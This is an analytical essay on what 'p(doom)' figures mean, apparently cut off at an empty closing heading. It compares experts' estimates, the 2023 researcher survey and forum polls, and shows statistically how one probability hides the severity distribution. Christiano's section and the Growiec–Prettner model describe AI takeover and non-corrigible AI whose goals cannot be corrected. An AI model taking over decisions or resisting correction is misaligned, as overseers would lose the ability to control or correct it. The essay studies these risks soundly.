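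Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the vaguest description of the seven. "Really, really badly" could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship, or a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, explained some of the reasoning behind his 20%. He put a 50% chance on AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. The product of those two numbers is more than 25%, so the 20% must also reflect something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fall short of catastrophe. His figure also includes deliberate misuse by people, which Ord's estimate for unaligned AI may not.

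LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, compares doom with other disasters. Scribner quotes him as saying it is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In 2024 he was reported as saying it was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, which lists usually give as "below 0.01%". The two comparisons imply very different upper limits. Ord, for instance, puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets. LeCun clearly thinks the risk is small, but a reader needs someone else's estimate of the other disaster to turn either remark into a percentage.

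Ord has explained roughly how he reached his 1 in 10. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that AI has about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. If the catastrophe requires such AI, his estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 5 once it exists. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive in that time, but otherwise agrees with Ord, should therefore say about 20%.

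Journalists usually print these figures in one list. Scribner warns readers that the meaning of "doom" varies, but doesn't say what each speaker means by it. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then gives a table that includes Amodei at 10–25%. This makes Amodei look about as worried about extinction as Hubinger, which Amodei's words don't support. Figures for different events shouldn't be listed in the same column, even if Shendruk's main complaint is right and every such number is a hunch expressed as a percentage.

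### Christiano's separate numbers

Paul Christiano has published the clearest breakdown. He helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback, and in April 2023 he wrote a short post because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. Instead of one p(doom) he gave probabilities for three events that partly overlap:

- **AI takeover: 22%.** AI systems that neither share our values nor care much about helping us end up governing the world. This is the sum of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later.
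- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** "Powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11% and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9%.
- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without takeover, and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people "driving ourselves crazy".

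The numbers are easier to compare when they are divided into outcomes that don't overlap. Christiano said that almost all of the takeover risk falls within the same ten years, so simple subtraction gives this table:

| Irreversibly damaged future | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive ten years |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| Without an AI takeover | 9% | 15% |
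| Total | 20% | 26% |

So more than half of the 46% covers futures in which most people are still alive ten years later. Depending on what counts as doom, Christiano's p(doom) could be 11% (AI takes over and most people die), 20%, 22% or 46%.

None of these is a probability of extinction, although lists sometimes present the 20% that way. When a reader asked what "dying" covered, Christiano said he meant more than half of humanity. He had called the 9% an "additional extinction probability" in one place, which he admitted was imprecise. He also would not describe every death in the 20% as "from AI", because in some of these futures AI and other technologies speed up change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards.

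The post's figures also take into account what people will do to reduce the risk. When asked in the comments about a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover, Christiano raised his 15% estimate for takeover by systems built by humans to about 50%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. But he was unsure whether "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since companies have their own reasons to make products that behave well.

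On 3 May 2023, six days after the post, the Independent ran a headline saying that the "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom". Lists still put 50% beside Christiano's name. The headline misleads mainly by omitting that most people survive the first ten years in more than half of the futures counted as doom. The rounding does little harm, since he had warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and that his numbers deserved about half a significant figure. Specialists also misread his position. One, whose own figure for an irreversibly damaged future was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that their figures were so close.

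The breakdown still doesn't clearly classify some outcomes, so the other 54% isn't simply the probability of a good future. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post that charts the figures, objects that reading it that way leaves out disasters that last a very long time and then end, such as an immortal dictator ruling everyone for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. That future is neither good nor irreversibly damaged. Another participant in the 2023 discussion handled this by assigning 31% to doom, 36% to things being fine, and 33% to whatever didn't fit the categories.

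The split also reveals disagreements that the totals hide. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of extinction by 2050 of at least 9%. If both refer to AI, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). For Christiano, most humans die within ten years of powerful AI in 43% of the irreversibly damaged futures (20/46), and extinction must make up less. Buterin's total is much lower, but extinction makes up a larger share of it.

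Christiano returned to the subject in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a statement quoted in Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, he again distinguishes losing control from people dying, and gives no percentage for either. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" if that happens.

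He said more about takeover that November, in three lectures whose text appears in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He describes a takeover as AI systems making the decisions on Earth as humans do now, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as one person facing the US military. He sees a "high risk" of this within three years. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of takeover would be roughly even. He hopes realistic policy responses would make it much lower, but he still calls the risk "exceptionally high". He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but doesn't estimate how many.

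This coin flip is most comparable to the 50% Christiano gave in the 2023 comments for a world that made no effort, and by that measure his estimate has hardly moved. The conditions aren't identical, since a company can hurry and still take some precautions, but comparing the coin flip with his 22% from 2023 would wrongly suggest that his estimate has more than doubled. The clearer change is in timing. In an interview the same month, which Zvi (2026) discusses at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk, over the next year, of losing control was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

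Even sympathetic writers changed the meaning of the new figure when they shortened it. Christiano gave a 50% chance of takeover if people press ahead as fast as they can. Zvi keeps that condition but replaces takeover with "things end disastrously". In his introduction to the lectures, Rob Wiblin keeps takeover and at first includes the condition, but then urges people to help bring the risk "down from 50%", as though 50% were Christiano's estimate for the world as it is.

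### The researcher survey

Single figures from famous people may be unrepresentative, so reports often cite a survey instead. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in the largest survey of its kind up to then. They asked about five levels of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, and also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question had three versions, and different respondents saw different ones.

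| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | About 1,300 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | About 660 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | About 660 | 5% | 14.4% |

The figure in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first. If people's inability to control AI causes a catastrophe, then advances in AI have caused it too, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Different groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the median doubled when the question named a particular way for things to go wrong. Perhaps spelling out the mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in this survey can come from the wording alone. Shendruk quotes the researchers'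 warning that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly.

Nobody can divide these answers afterwards into extinction and disempowerment. Take three invented researchers:

- The first gives extinction 5% and disempowerment nothing.
- The second gives extinction 0.5% and a cruel, permanent loss of control 4.5%.
- The third gives extinction 5% and a comfortable loss of control 40%, but doesn't consider a comfortable life "similarly" severe.

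All three answer 5%, but their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of ten, and the third puts the chance of disempowerment at almost half. Respondents have to decide for themselves which kinds of disempowerment the word "similarly" covers, and the survey doesn't record what they decide.

A consistent respondent can't think extinction alone is more likely than extinction or something else, so among those who answered that version of the question, the median probability of extinction over the next 100 years should be no higher than 5%. How far below 5% it lies is unknown. Subtracting the median of a later survey that asked only about extinction from 5% wouldn't settle this, because that survey would have different respondents and the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences.

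Other survey rounds have the same difficulty, though their wording differs. If Anyone Builds It, the collection that quotes Hinton, also cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of 738 researchers put at least a 10% chance on an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example in that wording, so a researcher thinking of a permanent surveillance state could have given the same answer.

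### Polls on where doom begins

A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people for the mildest outcome they would still call doom. It assumed that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across the board, and ranked eleven scenarios from worst to mildest. The worst was a catastrophe of suffering, followed by extinction, futures in which an AGI keeps about a thousand people alive, and the loss of a tenth of humanity, with and without a takeover. Next were two bloodless takeovers in which human welfare rises rapidly but people can't settle space. In the mildest scenarios, humans stay in control and grow richer, but inequality is much greater.

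About 80% of the poll's 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. That supports the view that most people use the word in roughly its everyday sense, even on a forum where Bostrom's definition is familiar. Twelve people estimated the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. Since the typical respondent left disempowerment out, the median p(doom) was 15% as well. Someone who held both median views and counted both outcomes as doom would have said 30%.

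These numbers are very small. Even in a random sample, 17 out of 21 would be compatible with anything from about 60% to 92% of the whole population. This sample was self-selected, and people who spend time on a poll about doom probably have unusual views about it. Only five to seven people answered each of the last three questions. The scale also imposes one ranking of the scenarios on everyone, so somebody who thinks a peaceful permanent takeover is worse than the death of a tenth of humanity has no good place to put the line. One commenter counted 25 question marks in the poll, which was billed as quick, and said a proper response would take many hours.

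Disagreement about "disempowerment" also arose in another survey, of people who work on existential risk. One respondent would not apply the word to a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

The person who ran the forum poll gave about 15% to a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60% to disempowerment without one. They count both as doom, so their p(doom) is roughly 75%, but most of the other respondents would have reported the same beliefs as 15%. The poll then asked how high p(doom) must be before developing AGI becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%. The pollster answered 80%, explaining that most of the doom they counted was a fairly gentle takeover, after which AGI might still help to end poverty, ageing and factory farming.

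## What is lost when a distribution becomes one probability

Even if everyone defined doom as AI killing at least 800 million of the world's 8 billion people by 2100, two people with the same p(doom) could expect very different amounts of harm.

### Three forecasts of 10%

Three imaginary forecasters use this threshold, and each has a p(doom) of 10%.

| Forecaster | Extinction | 1 billion deaths | 100 million deaths | No deaths | p(doom) | Expected deaths |
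|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 800 million |
| B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100 million |
| C | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 140 million |

C's expected deaths, for example, are 10% of 1 billion plus 40% of 100 million.

A expects eight times as many deaths as B. They differ only above the threshold, where 1 billion deaths and 8 billion deaths both count as doom. B and C differ only below it. C sees a 50% chance that AI will kill at least 100 million people, more than the Second World War killed, while B sees a 10% chance.

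The missing information can matter a lot for policy. Suppose governments could halve the death toll of any AI disaster, perhaps by stockpiling food and medicine. On A's view, the worst case falls from 8 billion deaths to 4 billion, so the stockpiles save 400 million lives in expectation, but p(doom) stays at 10%. On B's view, the death toll falls to 500 million, which no longer counts as doom, so p(doom) drops to zero even though the stockpiles save only 50 million lives in expectation. Someone who judged the policy by its effect on p(doom) would call it useless if A is right and a complete success if B is right, even though it saves eight times as many lives in A's case.

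A policy that prevented only the smaller disasters would save 40 million lives in expectation on C's view. It would not change anyone's p(doom).

### How much harm a p(doom) allows

With X again standing for the share of the population that AI kills, t for the threshold and p for p(doom), expected harm splits into two parts:

E[X] = p × E[X | doom] + (1 − p) × E[X | no doom].

The first average is the expected harm if doom happens, and the second is the expected harm if it doesn't. A p(doom) figure gives p but neither average. For C, doom always means 1 billion deaths. If doom doesn't happen, the chance of 100 million deaths is 40/90, so the second average is about 44.4 million. The expected total is 0.1 × 1 billion + 0.9 × 44.4 million, or 140 million deaths.

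The threshold does limit the two averages. Doom kills at least a share t and at most everyone, so the first average lies between t and 1. Any other outcome kills less than t, so the second lies between 0 and t. Putting in the lowest and highest values gives

pt ≤ E[X] < p + (1 − p)t.

If someone gives a 10% probability to doom, defined as AI killing at least a tenth of humanity (p = 0.1, t = 0.1), the expected share of humanity killed can lie anywhere between 1% and 19%, or between 80 million and 1.52 billion people. It is 1% if they think doom would kill exactly a tenth of humanity and AI would otherwise kill no one. It is close to 19% if they think doom would kill everyone and AI will kill almost a tenth of humanity even if doom is avoided. Few people hold the second view, but the range still runs from 1% to 10% if we assume that AI kills no one unless doom happens.

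The width of the range is p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t. The first term comes from not knowing how bad doom would be, and the second from not knowing how bad the other outcomes would be. In this example, each term is 9 percentage points.

Extinction is the strictest definition of doom and the clearest about the event, but it is the least informative about total deaths. It removes the first term, because every doom then kills everyone (t = 1). But the second term grows to 90 points, because a disaster that kills 7 billion people now counts as "no doom". A 10% chance of extinction is therefore compatible with an expected death toll of anything from 10% of humanity to nearly all of it.

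Giving probabilities for a few more severity thresholds makes the estimate of expected harm much more precise. The imaginary forecaster in the earlier table of severity bands puts the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity at 15%. Given only that figure, the expected share of humanity killed could be anywhere from 1.5% to 23.5%. Adding the table's other three thresholds narrows the range to between 7.6% and 13.6%.

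Expected deaths would be a poor replacement for p(doom) because an average also discards information. Someone who is certain that AI will cause a disaster that kills exactly 800 million people, and that most people will survive it, has a p(doom) of 100%. Yet that person has the same expected deaths as A, who thinks humanity will probably be fine but might end.

Neither number shows what happens to humanity's long-term future, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as a separate question from a catastrophe's immediate severity. If Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome after a mass-death catastrophe, and r is the probability of an existential outcome without one, then

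P(existential catastrophe) = p(1 − Q) + (1 − p)r.

Suppose B thinks humanity would almost certainly recover from 1 billion deaths (Q = 99%), but sees a 20% chance that, if no disaster happens, humanity permanently loses control without anyone dying. If B counts that loss as existential, B's estimate of existential risk is about 18%. If A expects nothing bad apart from extinction, A's estimate is 10%. B therefore expects an eighth as many deaths as A but estimates a higher existential risk.

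### Equal doom, unequal hope

A p(doom) figure also leaves out how good the other futures are. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out the possibilities as a tree with four branching points:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂ is the probability that such AI, once it exists, takes over the most important decisions;
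- p₃ is the probability that, after a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing;
- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at first is not "corrigible", meaning that it cannot correct those goals when circumstances change or people learn that the goals were flawed.

There are two paths to doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment. Either the AI takes over with bad goals, or it takes over with good goals that later go wrong and that nobody can correct. Adding the two gives

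p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The best outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", occurs only if an AI takes over and its goals are good and stay good. Its probability is p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). In the remaining futures, either transformative AI never arrives and growth continues much as before, or it arrives without taking over and growth is somewhat faster.

The paper gives several sets of inputs that roughly reproduce the p(doom) figures of well-known people. Three of these sets produce a p(doom) between 15% and 20%. The formulas also give the probabilities of the other outcomes.

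| Scenario | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Cornucopia | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 18.75% | 6.25% | 75% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 70% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15.2% | 64.8% | 20% |

Growiec and Prettner pair these with Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk respectively, but the inputs are the economists' own illustrations, not the views of those three people. As far as the economists knew, no one had asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

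A moderate p(doom) can come from a small chance of a takeover that would probably go badly, or from a large chance of one that would probably go well. The chance of cornucopia is about 6% in the first scenario, 11% in the second and 65% in the third. In this model doom and cornucopia both require a takeover, so their probabilities add up to p₁p₂. Given a takeover, the probability of doom is 75% in the first scenario and 19% in the third. Someone who believes the first scenario has good reason to try to prevent a takeover, while someone who believes the third might want to make sure it goes smoothly.

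How much this matters depends on how much better cornucopia is than ordinary life. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare with a standard formula in which a parameter θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people get richer, welfare can rise without limit if θ is 1 or less, but approaches a ceiling if θ is above 1.

Suppose, as a simplification, that people now consume ten times what they need to survive and would consume 10,000 times what they need in cornucopia. Doom counts as 0, life at today's level counts as 1, and life stays at that level if there is no takeover. With θ = 1, cornucopia is worth 4, and the expected welfare of the three scenarios is 1.00, 1.12 and 2.79. The second scenario beats the first despite its slightly higher p(doom), and the third is far better than both. With θ = 2, cornucopia is worth only about 1.11, and the three scenarios come to 0.82, 0.82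 and 0.92. All three are now worse than staying at today's level, and scenarios with a lower p(doom) rank higher.

So p(doom) is a fairly good guide for someone who thinks great wealth adds little to a decent life, but a poor one for someone who thinks it adds a lot. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which match most estimates of how people treat risks to their own consumption. With those values, they find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to remove the risk of extinction, and might choose not to build transformative AI if that risk could not be removed. They also warn that it is unclear whether a value estimated from individual choices should be applied to risks to everyone.

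The tree contains no path to catastrophe through accidents or deliberate misuse, as the paper acknowledges, so it omits any disaster that kills a billion people without a takeover. It also classes permanent rule by a benevolent AI as the best possible future. Anyone who considers that a disastrous loss of self-government would add the third scenario's 64.8% to the 15.2% and report a p(doom) of 80%.

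### Yes-or-no forecasts and real exposure

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, use traders' terms to distinguish the probability of an event from its size. A "binary" is a bet or forecast with a yes-or-no result, while a "vanilla" exposure brings a gain or loss that varies in size. They argue that real-world exposures are mostly vanilla, and that binaries capture them poorly. P(doom) is a binary forecast, but people are exposed to the harm itself, which could be a billion deaths or eight billion.

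Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, illustrates the difference between a probability and an average outcome with a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably rise, but has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if the possible fall is large enough. Suppose the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but its average change is a fall of 1.2%.

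The story comes from Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, which also works out how large the error can be. Someone who knows only a threshold and the probability of crossing it might estimate the expected harm from crossing as p × t. This is correct if every event that crosses the threshold does exactly the same amount of harm as one that barely crosses it. Otherwise it is too low, by the factor

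E[X | X ≥ t] / t.

For A this factor is 10, because extinction kills ten times as many people as the threshold requires. For B it is 1.25.

For a thin-tailed quantity such as human height, the factor (the average value above a threshold, divided by the threshold) approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Most people over seven feet tall are only slightly over. Under a power law, which fits some kinds of disaster better, the factor stays above 1 however high the threshold. Multiplying the severity by k divides the probability of exceeding it by k^α, where α is fixed, and the factor approaches α/(α − 1) if α is above 1. This gives 1.5 if α is 3, but about 7.7 if α is 1.15. Taleb concludes that such cases have no typical "collapse" or "disaster", so a forecast that one will happen does not settle how much harm to prepare for. He compares such a forecast to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to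 anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

This result applies less strongly to deaths from AI, because a death toll cannot exceed the population. Taleb treats the number of victims as practically unlimited. That is reasonable when the limit is far above the threshold, but a threshold of 800 million deaths is already a tenth of the population. If deaths follow the power law with α = 1.15 up to the size of the population, and all the remaining probability is assigned to extinction, the factor is about 2.9 instead of 7.7. Multiplying p(doom) by the threshold would still understate the expected deaths from doom by almost two thirds. Nobody knows whether AI harm follows a power law, so these figures show only how much the shape of the tail can matter.

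Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what forecasting tournaments can achieve. In 2022 Taleb and others called the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant for that purpose. The organisers had picked questions that would resolve soon and whose probabilities seemed to lie between 10% and 90%, so that forecasters could learn from the results. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that assessing a risk such as a war that kills millions requires probability distributions over the whole range of outcomes. Taleb and three co-authors answered in *The Probability Conflation* (2023), which reports an even greater gap between the expected size of extreme losses and the probability of suffering them.

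The two sides therefore agree that one yes-or-no probability is the wrong tool for measuring extreme harm. They disagree about whether such probabilities are useful anyway, and Tetlock and colleagues have the better argument. Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology kills everyone, and society lacks the resources to guard against them all, so somebody has to judge which stories are too unlikely to act on. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Such a president would surely have done quite a lot without waiting for a full distribution of deaths.

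The example works partly because people already had a rough idea of how bad pandemics can be. A president who heard that p(doom) had risen from 1% to 10% would need to ask what the person giving the figure meant by doom.

Tetlock and colleagues also recommend that forecasters estimate how likely events are and that policymakers decide how much risk should trigger an alarm. Anyone who gives a p(doom) mixes these jobs by choosing which outcomes are bad enough to count, which is a value judgement, and then reporting the result as a forecast. A policymaker who sets a different threshold cannot work out the probability they need from that figure.

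### What medical statisticians found

Medical researchers have long studied the effects of dichotomisation, which means replacing a graded measurement with two categories. A common example is a trial that measures how much weight each patient loses but counts only how many lose at least 5%.

Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real relationship) by as much as discarding a third of the data would. *Checking assumptions*, a more recent paper on health research, puts the loss at 36% for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.4, and adds that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the median.

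*Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) calculates how many more patients a clinical trial needs if it compares the share of patients above a threshold instead of average outcomes. It assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution and that the treatment shifts the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. A trial that compares averages needs 526 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting this shift. A trial that uses a threshold needs at least 827 per group, and it needs that few only when the threshold is halfway between the two averages. If the threshold is so far out in the tail that only 2.9% of treated patients and 1.8% of the others cross it, the trial needs 4,053 per group.

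Most people's doom thresholds are also far out in the tail, where dichotomisation loses the most information in this calculation. The comparison is limited because the medical figures describe samples of patients, whereas one person's belief has no sample size, and because AI harm is very unlikely to follow a normal distribution. The medical figures apply more directly to studies that use p(doom) as a measurement, such as tests of whether reading an argument changes how much harm people expect. Such a study could easily miss a real shift because few people moved much probability across the threshold.

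Other problems with dichotomisation apply to p(doom) in much the same way. Altman and Royston point out that dichotomisation makes cases just either side of the cut look very different and hides the variation within each group. Snapinn and Jiang note that losing 5.1% of one's weight is hardly different from losing 4.9%, but considerably different from losing 20%. Similarly, 799 million deaths would not count as doom but 801 million would, and 801 million would count the same as extinction.

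Sorting outcomes into two categories sometimes reveals a difference that the average hides. Snapinn and Jiang describe a treatment that leaves the average unchanged but causes more patients to do very well and more to do badly. Comparing averages would show no difference, but counting patients above a high threshold would. They recommend looking at several thresholds as well as the average.

Dividing a scale into more categories preserves more information, and Altman and Royston say that with four or five groups the loss can be quite small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked for probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. But one of its main results uses a single cut. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That count treats a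 risk with a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of negligible harm the same as one with a 10% chance of catastrophe that will otherwise do severe harm, although the two can be distinguished in the experts' full answers.

### When one number is enough

There are situations in which none of this matters. The simplest is when losses take only two values. If doom always costs L and every other outcome costs a smaller amount M, the expected loss is

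pL + (1 − p)M = M + p(L − M).

Since L and M are fixed, a higher p always means a higher expected loss, so people can rank policies by p(doom) alone. They still need to know L − M to decide how much a policy is worth. Cutting p by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (L − M), which might justify spending millions or trillions, depending on the size of that difference.

A decision can also be yes-or-no when the harm varies by degree. Snapinn and Jiang accept a cut-off when crossing it has real consequences, such as admitting a patient to hospital. If a treaty required countries to stop training larger AI systems once the chance of 800 million deaths passed 1%, officials would need only that probability to apply the rule, but the people writing the treaty would have to consider other levels of harm to decide whether the rule was a good one.

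The more common defence of a single number is that one outcome is so much worse than the rest that nothing else matters. For many people who worry about AI, that outcome is extinction. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the expected loss of life is ten million times greater under A's forecast than under B's, and the 40 million deaths that separate B from C equal the expected loss from a four-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction.

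The arithmetic is correct, but it supports using the probability of extinction, not a p(doom) with a lower threshold. With a threshold of 800 million deaths, A and B have the same p(doom), even though A has a 10% chance of extinction and B has none. Smaller disasters can also matter by making extinction more likely. If a disaster that kills a billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction later, B's extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 rather than zero. By the same arithmetic, that added risk counts for 10,000 times as much as the expected deaths from the disaster itself.

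Extinction outweighs everything else by this much only if several value judgements are true, including Bostrom's assumptions that possible lives count as much as actual ones and that their value adds up. Someone who cares mainly about existing people would see extinction as eight times as bad as a billion deaths, a large difference but not large enough to make the smaller disaster negligible. That person needs a severity distribution, or at least the expected number of deaths.

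A p(doom) that covers the whole century counts extinction next year and extinction in 2100 as the same loss, which is reasonable only if welfare in the distant future matters nearly as much as welfare today. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, so extinction at any date is an infinite loss. With discounting, later extinction is a smaller loss. If yearly welfare stays constant, extinction a century from now would destroy 82% of the future's present value at a discount rate of 0.2% a year, the lowest they test, but less than 1% at 5%, the highest.

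The futures in which humanity survives must also be roughly equal in value, or at least differ by much less than the gap between survival and doom. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges this assumption. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares an action with doing nothing by splitting its expected benefit into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

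Here P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for acting and doing nothing. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero. The first part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. P(doom) captures the first part if "doom" means existential catastrophe, but it doesn't capture the second.

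Forethought gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If the undamaged future is worth 100, removing the extinction risk adds 1 and the permanent loss subtracts 5, so the world government lowers the probability of doom but makes the future worse in expectation. People who disagree usually think the loss of value would be much smaller or would not last, and both are claims about the futures that p(doom) groups together as "no doom".

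Bostrom himself has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if there is a wide range of plausible futures whose value varies continuously. Whether AI outcomes are like that or fall into two distinct groups is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on values. Two futures that are almost equally good to someone who cares about health and comfort may differ greatly in value to someone who cares about liberty or how many people exist.

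A weaker defence does not require any outcome to outweigh the others completely. Bostrom proposed "maxipok", the rule that people acting for the good of the world should maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this may be a valuable rule of thumb even if the strong version is false. That seems right when the available policies differ mainly in their effect on the probability of catastrophe. If two ways of testing AI systems cost the same and would lead to similar societies, it is sensible to pick whichever lowers p(doom) more. The rule is much less safe for choices such as the world government, where the same policy changes both the chance of survival and the kind of future the survivors would have.

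## How two categories can look like two clusters

P(doom) sorts every future into doom or not doom. This makes it easy to picture AI outcomes as two clusters, with catastrophes in one, futures that turn out fine in the other, and very little in between, but the sorting is not evidence that the clusters exist. They may exist. For example, an AI that could overpower humanity at all might be able to do so completely. But charts of AI risk can also show two peaks for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

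### What counts as two peaks

A distribution is bimodal if its density, meaning the probability per unit of the scale, rises to a peak, falls, and then rises to another. The peaks can differ in height. A lump of probability on a single value, such as a 5% chance that exactly 100% of people die, also counts as a peak. Two bars can't show this pattern because there is nothing between them to form the dip. A reader therefore can't tell from a p(doom) alone whether the forecaster's severity distribution is bimodal.

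If a forecaster has written down a whole severity distribution, anyone can check it for a dip between peaks. Survey answers are harder to check, because chance gives almost every histogram a few bumps. Statisticians often use the dip test, which finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If samples of the same size from a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce so large a gap, the data probably have more than one peak. Another test smooths the histogram until only one peak is left, and the more smoothing this takes, the stronger the evidence for several peaks.

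Round numbers can distort the results of both tests. People tend to answer 5%, 10% or 50% rather than 7% or 43%, which creates real peaks in the data even if people aren't divided into camps. Irving's 50%, which he chose as the middle of a wide range, would add to the peak at 50%.

### Three distributions that can have two peaks

A two-peaked chart of AI risk could be showing any of these:

- one person's severity distribution;
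- the spread of p(doom) figures across many people;
- one person's uncertainty about which probability is right.

A peak in a forecaster's distribution of harm implies nothing about peaks in the group's p(doom) figures or in the forecaster's uncertainty about their own figure, and the same holds in reverse. Suppose 100 forecasters all think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 90% chance that it kills nobody, and all are sure of the 10%. Each forecaster's distribution of harm has two peaks, one at no deaths and one at everyone dead, but the group's p(doom) figures have a single peak at 10%, and each forecaster is certain of that figure.

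Now suppose half of them expect AI to kill about 10 million people and the other half expect about 1 billion, and each is sure the true number is within a factor of four of their estimate. If doom starts at 100 million deaths, the first half gives a p(doom) of 0% and the second half gives 100%, even though each person's severity distribution has only one peak.

Uncertainty about the right probability is the hardest of these to interpret, because it depends on what the person imagines learning. A forecaster with a p(doom) of 10% might think that ten more years of alignment research would move the figure to either 2% or 18%, with equal chances. If the same forecaster could see the future, the figure would have a 90% chance of moving to 0% and a 10% chance of moving to 100%. Any p(doom) can become two peaks at the ends of the scale this way, so a chart of someone's uncertainty means little unless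 it specifies what information the person imagines learning.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that disagreement between language models and individual models' uncertainty moved in opposite directions. Kauk asked 241 models a question from the 2023 researcher survey, requesting both a probability and a range that should contain the right probability with 90% confidence. The newer half of the models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 5.5 for the older half, but newer models also tended to give ranges with higher upper ends. Letting models reason for as long as possible raised the upper end by 2.7 points on average and barely changed the estimate itself.

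Kauk warns that these answers probably echo published polls, so they are poor evidence about the risk.

### Cutting up a smooth scale

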